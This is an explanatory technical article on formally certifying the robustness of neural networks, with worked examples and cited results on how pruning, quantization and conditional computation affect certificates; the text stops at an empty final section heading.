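# Formal verification of pruned, early-exit and sparsely routed neural networks

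## What does it mean to certify a network, and what do efficiency methods change?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". Engineers usually test a network by running it on examples it did not see in training and counting the errors. Formal verification, which computer scientists first developed for ordinary programs, instead requires a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set, even when there are infinitely many. As networks have come to need more computation, engineers have learned to reduce it by deleting parts of a network, stopping the calculation early, or sending each input through only some of the parts. Each of these methods changes the calculation, and a proof applies only to one exact calculation, so it is not obvious that a network can be both formally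 verified and made more efficient in these ways.

In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) points out that one can prove a program computes factorials, but not that a network recognizes cats, because nobody can define a picture of a cat mathematically. Verification therefore aims to prove narrower properties that one can write down. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the answer. Networks often lack it, and Albarghouthi cites work in which minor vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system miss the sign.

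### What a certificate covers

A classifier computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Take one input x₀ and a radius r. The ball around x₀ is the set of all inputs within distance r of it:

B = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r }

A network is locally robust at an input x₀ for a given radius if it gives every input within that distance of x₀ the same label as x₀. Researchers most often measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the region around x₀ a box. For images, a radius of 8/255 then lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

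*SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), restates the property as a minimization. For each wrong label, the problem is to find the smallest margin between the right label's score and the wrong label's score anywhere in the ball. If that margin is above zero for every wrong label, no input in the ball can change the answer. A certificate is a proof of this for one input and one radius.

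"Certify" here means "prove". When aviation authorities certify equipment, they approve it for use, and a mathematical certificate could at most be one piece of evidence in an application for that approval. Such a certificate is also strictly local. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a second photograph taken from across the road, unless the second lies in the same ball.

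A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. It has three possible answers: SAFE (it has a proof), UNSAFE (it has found a counterexample, an input in the ball with a different label) and UNKNOWN. A verifier is sound if it never answers SAFE when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches SAFE or UNSAFE. The time condition is important, and the developers of the verifier PyRAT include it when they call their tool complete for ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Attack programs search for counterexamples by trial and error, so they can establish UNSAFE but not SAFE.

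A network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that a verifier also certifies. It can fall well below ordinary accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives figures for image classifiers trained to be certifiable. One of them labels 83.54% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is 66.04%. Another, for the larger radius of 8/255, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Both certified figures are lower limits on the true share, because the verifier stopped working on an image after 1,000 seconds. For the first network, 6.58% of the images reached this time limit without a result.

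### How a verifier works

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, x, and adds constants to get h = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Each neuron then outputs its value of h if that value is positive and zero otherwise, which is written z = max(0, h).

The cheapest way to follow a whole ball through such a network is interval bound propagation. It carries an interval for each neuron instead of a single number, with a centre μ and a radius r. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, give the rule for the weighted sums of one layer:

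new centre = Wμ + b  new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which every incoming number moves in the direction that pushes the sum furthest. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint of the interval with zero.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to see the method work, and fail. Let the first neuron compute x₁ + x₂ and the second x₁ − x₂, and let the margin of the right label over its only rival be

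m = z₁ − z₂ + 0.25

At the input (2, 1), the neurons have the values 3 and 1, so the margin is 2.25 and the label is correct. Suppose each coordinate can move by up to 1. The first neuron then has centre 3 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval is 1 to 5. The second has centre 1 and radius 2, so its interval is −1 to 3, which ReLU reduces to 0 to 3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 1 − 3 + 0.25 = −1.75, which is below zero, so the answer is UNKNOWN.

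The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest value of the first neuron, which requires x₁ = 1, with the largest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 3. No single input can produce both values, but interval bounds don't account for the inputs the two neurons share.

Linear relaxation keeps that fact by expressing each neuron in terms of the inputs. The first neuron stays positive over the whole ball, so its ReLU does nothing and z₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second neuron is unstable: it is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. No straight line follows the kink at zero, so the verifier encloses the neuron between lines. If h can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

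z ≥ 0,  z ≥ h,  z ≤ u (h − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 3, the last line gives z₂ ≤ 0.75 (x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5. The lowest value of this bound in the ball is −0.25, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This is much closer, but it is still not a proof because the bound is negative.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the unstable neuron into its two cases. If the neuron is off, z₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 1.25. If it is on, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. Every input in the ball falls under one of these cases, and the margin is positive in both, so the answer is SAFE. At radius 1.2 the answer would be UNSAFE, because the ball would include the input (2, −0.2), which has a margin of −0.15.

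Each unstable neuron splits the problem into two cases, so k of them can produce as many as 2ᵏ. A verifier drops a branch as soon as the bounds settle it, so it rarely has to split every neuron, but it may have to in the worst case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues note in their survey that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. In practice, interval bounds are nearly useless on large networks trained in the ordinary way, but quite good on networks trained to keep those bounds tight.

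### What the tools can handle in 2026

The yearly competition is the best guide to current scale. In 2026 thirteen tools ran on the same standard tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Second came Vibecheck, with 3,108, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent. The results for α,β-CROWN on five sets of tasks show how unevenly the difficulty falls:

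| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Share that α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of difficulty. The winner handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of its 18 properties allow a change in only a single pixel. The transformers (the architecture behind language models) are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, because their attention layers contain operations that are difficult to bound tightly with straight lines. The percentages for the ResNets and transformers understate how well the tools do on an average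 image, because the designers removed the inputs that simple bounds already certify.

A SAFE answer is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. The competition also can't catch every mistake. A tool named ACT answered SAFE on all 200 transformer tasks, far more than any other tool. Those answers may be right, but the designers had already removed the inputs for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that this set may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so a network very close to violating a property can behave differently from its mathematical description.

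Language models are further from being certified. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports next-token checks on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 40% of 50 samples pass at a radius of 0.002. A pass is weaker than a certificate in the strict sense, because the method relies on an experimentally chosen safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate unsound results lowered the pass rate from 54% to 40%.

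Randomized smoothing avoids the size limit by certifying a vote instead of the network's single output. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs any classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no shift of the original input within a certain radius can change the result, and a wider margin gives a larger radius. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the method scales to ImageNet-sized models. The underlying network, run once on the plain input, gets no guarantee. The certificate also has a stated chance of error (0.1%, say) because the votes are a sample, and each prediction requires many runs of the network, which is a significant drawback when the aim is to save computation.

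### Three ways to compute less

Pruning permanently removes weights or neurons from a network, along with the multiplications they require. The pruning study by Li and colleagues distinguishes unstructured from structured pruning. Unstructured pruning deletes the individual weights that seem least useful. It preserves accuracy better, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from the scattered zeros. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or channels, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster but usually loses some accuracy.

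Early exits are extra outputs partway through a network that let it skip the later layers when an early answer looks confident enough. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule. Each exit converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and if the largest exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.9, the network returns the corresponding label and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next exit, and the final layer answers if no exit has.

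A mixture-of-experts layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. To save computation, a small gate selects only a few of them to run for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. The model can therefore store far more weights than it uses on any one token.

A pruned network still performs one fixed computation. Deleting the weight from x₂ to the second neuron in the example above sets one entry of W to zero, and the rule for centres and radii still applies, though the bounds may or may not get tighter. With early exits and experts, the computation depends on the input. Albarghouthi observes that even networks with loops are simple by the standards of software, because the length of the input determines how many times the loop will run. In a general program, that number may depend on the input values in a complicated way. Gates make networks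 somewhat more like general programs, and Elboher and colleagues note that classical verification techniques assume a fixed output layer, which an early-exit network does not have.

Every ReLU also switches between two cases, on and off, which branch and bound is designed to handle. Both cases give zero at h = 0, so the output does not jump there, and the same layers follow either way. Two routes through a gated network, however, need not agree anywhere. Suppose the small example had a gate that used the first neuron alone whenever that neuron's value exceeded 2, and also used the second neuron otherwise. Over the ball of radius 1, the first neuron ranges from 1 to 5, so the ball contains inputs of both kinds. Two nearby inputs that give the first neuron values of 1.99 and 2.01 would go through different formulas, and a bound on one formula would not establish a bound on the other.

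One of the competition's benchmarks was designed to avoid this problem. It is based on learned indexes, which use neural networks to predict where a database keeps a record. The original design is a tree in which a first network predicts which of several second-stage networks should handle the query. The benchmark's designers, whose account Ladner and colleagues reproduce, say this "switch" was inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported. The designers therefore trained a single larger network to do the whole task, with every part running on every query.

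## Does a certificate for the original network still hold after compression?

A certificate does not automatically hold after compression, because it is a proof about one exact function and compression produces a different one. In the small example above, the margin never falls below 0.25 in the ball of radius 1 around (2, 1). If pruning removes the weight from x₁ to the first neuron, z₁ becomes max(0, x₂), and the margin at (2, 1) is 1 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25. The pruned network still gives the right label at that point, so testing it there would not reveal a problem. But at (3, 0), which lies in the same ball, the margin is 0 − 3 + 0.25 = −2.75. The old proof fails because it relied on z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is no longer true.

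Quantization, which means storing weights in fewer bits, can also invalidate a certificate. Rounding every number in the example to a whole number changes only the constant 0.25, which becomes 0. The lowest margin in the ball then drops to 0, a tie between the two labels. By contrast, pruning the weight from x₂ to the second neuron leaves the lowest margin at 0.25, so the certified property still holds. The old certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether the property holds for the compressed network. An engineer can certify the new network from scratch, or try to prove that it stays close enough to the old one for the old result to apply.

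### How much change a certificate can absorb

Let f be the original network, g the compressed one, and y the right label. Suppose a verifier has proved that, everywhere in the ball, the original's score for y exceeds its score for every other label j by at least m. Suppose also that compression moves no score by more than δ anywhere in the ball. In the worst case the right label's score falls by δ while a rival's rises by δ, so

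g_y(x) − g_j(x) ≥ (f_y(x) − δ) − (f_j(x) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ

The compressed network is therefore certified whenever m > 2δ. With m = 0.30 and δ = 0.10, its margin is at least 0.10, so the certificate still holds. With δ = 0.16, the lower bound on the margin is −0.02, so the answer is UNKNOWN, but this isn't evidence of a counterexample. The margin would turn negative only if the two scores moved in opposite directions by almost the full 0.16 at an input where the original margin was already near its lowest. Bounding the change in the margin directly would remove the factor of two. For example, if compression never lowers the margin by more than 0.20, m = 0.30 is enough.

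Both m and δ must hold for every input in the ball. Comparing the two networks on 10,000 test images shows only that δ is at least the largest difference observed. A SAFE verdict with no reported margin implies only that m is above zero. Many verifiers stop as soon as their lower bound turns positive, which may leave very little margin for compression.

### What happens when the weights lose bits

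Quantization typically replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with small integers, which cheap, low-power chips can process quickly. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner study a scheme that reserves F bits for the fractional part of each number. It multiplies every weight by 2 to the power F and rounds to an integer. The chip then rounds again after each neuron's weighted sum.

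An extra bit of precision can make a quantized network less robust, because it can change whether a value is rounded up or down. Rounded to the nearest available value, 5/16 goes up to 1/2 with one fractional bit, down to 1/4 with two, and up to 3/8 with three. Giacobbe and colleagues build a seven-neuron network in which this kind of effect changes whether the network is robust. One fractional bit is enough to store all its weights exactly, so only the rounding of intermediate sums matters. Around the input 3/2, with radius 1, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits, but with two it gives the input 5/2 a different label.

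They then test a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons, trained on the standard MNIST images. A verifier for real-valued networks, Reluplex, judges the original, and their own bit-exact method judges five quantized versions. Both methods reach an answer on all versions for 244 images. Converted from percentages to numbers of images, the results of Giacobbe and colleagues are:

| Bits | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization | Robust in both | Attackable in both |
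|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 8 | 162 | 13 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 207 | 17 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 216 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 222 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 222 | 20 |

When an image is robust only before quantization, a correct proof about the original network gives false assurance about the network on the chip. At 6 bits there are 61 such images, a quarter of the total, but the 6-bit network labels only 73.4% of images correctly, so many of the 61 are probably images it mislabels even without perturbation. At 8 bits, where ordinary accuracy is 92.2%, there are seven such images, and at 10 bits there is one. Even at 10 bits, then, a certificate for the original network does not guarantee that the quantized network is robust.

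Counterexamples don't carry over reliably either. On images vulnerable in both versions, 20% of the attacks that Reluplex found failed against the 10-bit network. In an earlier draft, Giacobbe and colleagues show an altered digit that the floating-point network classifies as 0, the 9-bit network as 5, the 8-bit as 0 and the 7-bit as 5.

The margin rule explains this pattern. More bits reduce the largest possible rounding error, so δ falls and more certificates satisfy m > 2δ. When an input fails that condition, the outcome depends on which way the numbers happen to round, and it need not improve steadily with each added bit.

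Giacobbe and colleagues get exact answers by translating the chip's integer operations into a logical formula and passing it to a general-purpose solver. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10. On a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, the method worked at 6 bits, but every check at 7 bits or more timed out. Using fewer bits made exact verification easier here, but it also made the network worse.

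Fairness changed as well as robustness. The same study trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100, then computed the largest gap in predicted scores between two students who differed only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 21 at 6 bits. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the change.

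### Bounding the difference between two networks

The margin rule needs a proved value for δ. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting gives a very loose bound. For example, let f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is never more than 0.1, because both functions receive the same x.

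Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tried an even simpler test, which was to ask existing verifiers to prove that a network equals an identical copy of itself. One ran for several hours without finishing, and another could not have proved it in any amount of time. Their alternative, differential verification, follows both networks in lockstep and tracks the difference between each pair of matching neurons. For a weighted sum, the rule is

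new difference = Σ (old difference × new weight + old value × change in weight)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second is the difference introduced by compressing this layer. Suppose a neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, and rounding changes this to 2x₁ − 2x₂. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the first term is zero. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, the difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

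Applying ReLU to both neurons can shrink the difference between them, or remove it if both are off, but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. So the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and 1.1, regardless of whether either neuron is on. For the full example network, bounding the two networks separately puts the output difference between −25.76 and 22.93, while the lockstep method narrows this to between −0.53 and 6.81. If that is still too wide, the program halves the range of one input and tries again on each half. It picks the input that most affects the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects either output.

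The experiments cover 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognizing human activity from a phone's sensors, all compressed by cutting the weights from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds, while neither of the two single-network verifiers in the comparison proved more than 413. It did worse on the largest network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, proving only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255.

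*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improves the bounds in two ways. First, when a neuron is unstable, ReluDiff often has to replace a formula in the inputs with a fixed number, whereas NeuroDiff keeps a sloping bound, much as linear relaxation does for a single network. Second, NeuroDiff gives some of the uncertain differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. On the paper's example network, separate analysis bounds the output difference within [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56], sloping bounds to [−1.97, 1.42], and the added symbols to [−1.65, 1.18].

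The collision-avoidance networks produce scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and ReluDiff's target for them was δ = 0.05. By the margin rule, the original network's margin would then have to exceed 0.10, a tenth of the whole scale. NeuroDiff was also tested with δ = 0.01, which lowers the required margin to 0.02. For one set of inputs, it proved this bound on 41 of 45 networks, while an upgraded ReluDiff proved it on 15. On the largest digit network, a single pass of NeuroDiff gave an average δ of 0.20 when pixels could change by 3 grey levels and 1.30 when they could change by 8. The required margin therefore grows from 0.40 to 2.60 as the ball gets larger, while the original's lowest margin cannot increase, so a certificate is more likely to transfer at small radii.

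These experiments fall short of certifying pruned networks in two ways. ReluDiff's experiments bound the score of only one target label, but the margin rule requires a bound on every score that could matter. Also, both tools can represent pruning by setting weights to zero, but their experiments only reduced the weights to 16 bits. Pruning changes each affected weight much more, and these results don't indicate how large δ would then be.

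A more direct approach is to prove that two networks choose the same label for every input in the ball. If they do, a certificate for one also holds for the other, with no need for m or δ. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) tests this approach with a newer tool, VeryDiff, and finds that tracking the differences between the networks does not help to prove that they agree. This makes sense because a small difference between two networks doesn't show that they choose the same label unless we also know how far ahead the winning label was.

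### Reusing the old proof

The margin rule cannot certify the compressed network when m ≤ 2δ, even if that network is robust. Other methods verify the compressed network itself and reuse parts of the old proof only to save time. To keep the result sound, they check every reused part against the new weights.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, save their intermediate results as "templates". A template is a region of values at some middle layer from which the rest of the network always reaches the right label. Their tool, FANC, works as follows:

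1. It runs the original network up to the middle layer and grows a box around the resulting values, for as long as it can still prove the right label for everything in the box.
2. It compares the two networks' middle-layer values at the original input and widens the box in the few directions where they differ most.
3. It runs the verifier once on the later layers of the compressed network, to check that the widened box still leads to the right label.
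4. For each set of inputs to certify, it runs the verifier on the early layers only. If the result fits inside the box, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier continues to the output as usual.

In the worked example, the box lets one middle value range from 0.5 to 3.5 and another from −2 to 1. In one modified network, three separate sets of inputs land inside the box, so a single check of the later layers covers all three. In another, one of the three sets extends slightly outside the box in one direction, and the widening in step 2 fixes this.

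The speedup depends on having many sets of inputs that share a box. For example, to prove that no change to a 2 × 2 patch of pixels can fool a digit classifier, the verifier must check 729 patch positions per image. Ugare and colleagues report no overall speedup for the ordinary ball, in which every pixel may change a little. This is a serious restriction because the ball is the standard set of inputs to certify.

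On the problems that suit it, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as verifying from scratch for quantized networks, with a median of 1.55, and up to 2.8 times as fast for pruned ones, with a median of 1.48. These figures exclude the time spent making the templates. With that time included, verifying an original network and one quantized version together was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast. The speedup also shrank as more weights were pruned. On one network for recognizing digits, it was 2.78 with 60% of the weights removed, 1.09 at 70%, and 0.97 (a slight slowdown) at 80%. A convolutional network for colour photographs still showed a speedup of 1.31 at 90%, but the researchers pruned only its fully connected layers. All these figures measure time, not how many certificates remain valid after pruning.

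A branch-and-bound verifier can also reuse its record of which neurons it had to split. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues store this record as a tree in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). In the previous section's small example, the tree has one split, on the second neuron. After compression, the verifier can start from the two cases of that split instead of first trying and failing on the whole ball. The two cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so proving both on the new network is a complete proof. If one of them fails, the verifier splits it further.

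Their tool, IVAN, also discards splits that did little to improve the bounds the first time and favours neurons whose splits helped. In their example, verification takes nine bounding steps from scratch, five with the old tree, and three with the trimmed tree. The average speedup across their image classifiers was 2.4 times. Milder changes gave better results, with speedups of 1.9 to 4.4 times for 16-bit weights and 1.25 to 2.0 times for 8-bit weights. Hard problems gained most, including one that fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while easy problems became slightly slower. The method requires both networks to have the same architecture. A pruned network can qualify if its deleted weights stay in place as zeros, but these speedups are for quantized networks. The researchers also tested IVAN on large random changes to the weights.

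The margin rule reappears in a theorem from the same paper, about changes to the last layer alone. Let L be the lowest margin that the old tree proves, and let η be the greatest length of the list of values entering the last layer, treated as a vector. If e is the overall size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), no margin can move by more than √2 · e · η. The old tree therefore still proves the property as long as

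e ≤ L / (√2 · η)

With L = 0.30 and η = 10, the last layer's weights can change by about 0.021 in total. This limit is tight, but anyone can check it from the weights without running a verifier again.

Later work has extended these ideas, though often for a different purpose. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor to IVAN that estimates whether each branch of the tree will need to grow, and by how much. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses IVAN's saved cases to answer a series of related questions about one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. Applying that last idea to compression would take extra care, because a combination ruled out for the original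 weights may be possible in the compressed network. Reusing a list of useful splits carries less risk, since a poor list only slows the verifier down.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that reusing templates indiscriminately can slow verification down. Their tool, FastCert, first measures where templates are likely to save time and uses them only there, which makes it 1.3 times as fast on average as earlier template reuse. On one digit-recognition network analysed with simple intervals, they report a speedup of 1.02 for the earlier method and 1.40 for FastCert. These gains are modest for a line of work that began with the hope of making re-verification routine.

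### When the certificate covers a vote

Randomized smoothing needs a separate treatment, because it certifies a vote over noisy copies of an input. *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security such certificates provide, gives the standard formula for the certified radius:

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.10, the radius is 0.64.

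Compression changes some of the votes, so the old radius may be wrong. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) show how to reuse the original certificate to certify the modified network with very few new samples. They report speedups of up to 4.1 times over certifying from scratch.

The arithmetic of voting suggests why a few samples can be enough. If the two networks disagree on at most 2% of noisy copies, the winner loses at most two percentage points and the runner-up gains at most two. At worst, the shares become 0.88 and 0.12, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59. This is the margin rule applied to votes instead of scores. Estimating a rare disagreement also takes fewer samples than estimating a large share of the vote with the same precision. A slightly different network gets a slightly smaller radius, whereas a fixed-radius certificate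 would either hold or fail.

### The program that actually runs

Even a new proof about the compressed network may not cover the calculation the computer actually performs, because most verifiers ignore floating-point rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and software libraries often choose the order to suit the processor.

Rounding can cause errors in the verifier as well as in the deployed network. ReluDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the verifier's own rounding cannot make a bound tighter than it should be. This does not account for rounding in the deployed program, which in effect computes a third function, distinct from the original network and the compressed one.

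The margin rule also covers this third function if its error has a known bound. Suppose compression moves each score by at most δ₁ and the running code adds an error of at most δ₂. The certificate still holds when m > 2(δ₁ + δ₂). In the first example, with m = 0.30 and δ₁ = 0.10, the code's error must stay below 0.05. Ordinary 32-bit rounding errors are usually far smaller than that, but errors from low-precision arithmetic may not be, as the results at 6 and 7 bits indicate.

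"Quantized" can mean that only the weights are rounded or that the intermediate results are too. In the FANC experiments, Ugare and colleagues store weights as 8-bit integers but convert them back to floating-point numbers before calculating, so their proofs cover the rounded weights but not a chip that also rounds each intermediate sum to an integer. The bit-exact method of Giacobbe and colleagues does cover such a chip. Unlike floating-point sums, integer sums come out the same in any order if the chip reserves enough bits to avoid overflow, so the verified and deployed calculations can match exactly.

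Ugare and colleagues cite a 2021 International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which strongly emphasizes verification. They also describe how developers optimize a trained network, deploy it, and may optimize it again when the incoming data change. Developers mostly rely on testing at each step and rarely verify the network formally, because full verification requires too much computation. Each optimization produces a new function, and a proof submitted to a regulator for an earlier version would not cover it.

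## Are pruned networks easier or harder to certify than dense ones?

Pruned networks can be easier or harder to certify than dense ones. Li and colleagues removed about four-fifths of a network's convolutional weights, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.0% to 51.2%. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, removed 70% of a better network, and its certified accuracy fell from 62.8% to between 54.9% and 57.3%, depending on how they chose what to remove. Most of the disagreement seems to come from whether the researchers retrained what was left and how good the dense (unpruned) network was.

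Pruning can change both how robust a network is and how easily a verifier can prove its robustness, and not always in the same direction. If the verifier timed out on most inputs before pruning, it may certify more inputs afterward even though the network has become less robust.

### How removing weights can help

The simplest benefit of pruning is narrower intervals. In interval bound propagation, a layer turns the incoming radius r into |W| r, so setting a weight to zero can only shrink the new radius or leave it unchanged.

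Pruning can also reduce the number of unstable neurons, which means fewer loose bounds and splits. In the small example from earlier, the second neuron is unstable because it ranges from −1 to 3. Pruning its weight on x₂ changes that range to 1 to 3. Both neurons are then always on, so linear bounds are exact and prove robustness in a single pass, whereas the dense network needed a split.

Structured pruning also makes verification faster. Li and colleagues found that, for networks trained to be certifiable, each extra 30% of channels removed cut verification time by about half. Memory use fell too at high sparsity, which helped because their dense network was the largest they could fully verify on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

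The best early evidence for these benefits comes from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They began with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack program has altered to fool it. They then added ways of simplifying the network, one at a time, and ran an exact verifier on each version. The results are for handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

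| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Plus a penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Plus removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Plus removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The researchers gave the verifier an hour per image for the first network, which they tested on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others. Removing weights below 0.001 hardly changes what a network computes, yet it nearly halved the solving time and raised certified accuracy by seven points. Most of the accuracy gain probably came from the verifier finishing within the time limit more often, because its equations had fewer variables.

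Xiao and colleagues then trained for stability directly. An unstable neuron has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, so the product of the two is negative. The researchers' penalty, RS Loss, is

−tanh(1 + l · u)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the penalty is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for a very stable one. In one comparison on digits, a strong penalty left 16% as many unstable neurons, made verification 65 times as fast, and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point.

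On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, RS Loss raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy dropped from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under a strong attack dropped from 31.28% to 26.78%. The true share of correct and robust answers lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, so it was between 7% and 31% before and between 20% and 27% after. The network became much easier to verify, but we can't tell from these figures whether it became more robust.

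### How removing weights can hurt

Whether a neuron is stable depends on where its interval lies as well as how wide it is. Take a neuron with four inputs, each between 0.9 and 1.1, and weights of 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Magnitude pruning, the standard method, removes the smallest weights first, so it removes the three negative ones:

| Weights of −0.5 left | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU | State |
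|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0 | always off |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | unstable |
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | always on |
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | always on |

Each deletion narrows the neuron's range before ReLU, as the formula implies. But the dense neuron is stable and outputs exactly zero over the whole ball, so it passes no uncertainty on. The first deletion makes it unstable, and every pruned version passes some uncertainty on.

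Pruning can also reduce the margin faster than it tightens the bounds. Suppose the right label leads its only rival by

m = x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.9

Suppose a network's margin is x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.9, which is 0.9 at the input (1, 1). If each coordinate can change by up to 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.54, to 0.36, so the network is robust there. Pruning the smaller weight leaves a margin of x₁ − 0.9. This can fall by only 0.3, but it starts at 0.1, so it reaches −0.2 when x₁ is 0.7. The pruned network still labels (1, 1) correctly but is no longer robust there.

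More generally, deleting a weight w from a linear margin removes w · x at the centre of the ball and reduces the uncertainty by |w| · r. For a mid-grey pixel with value 0.5 and a radius of 8/255, the first quantity is about 16 times the second, so the reduced uncertainty has little effect on the margin. Deleting a weight that supports the right label therefore nearly always lowers the worst-case margin, and deleting one that supports the rival raises it. Pruning can help reliably only if retraining adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the lost support.

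### What happens when researchers retrain the pruned network

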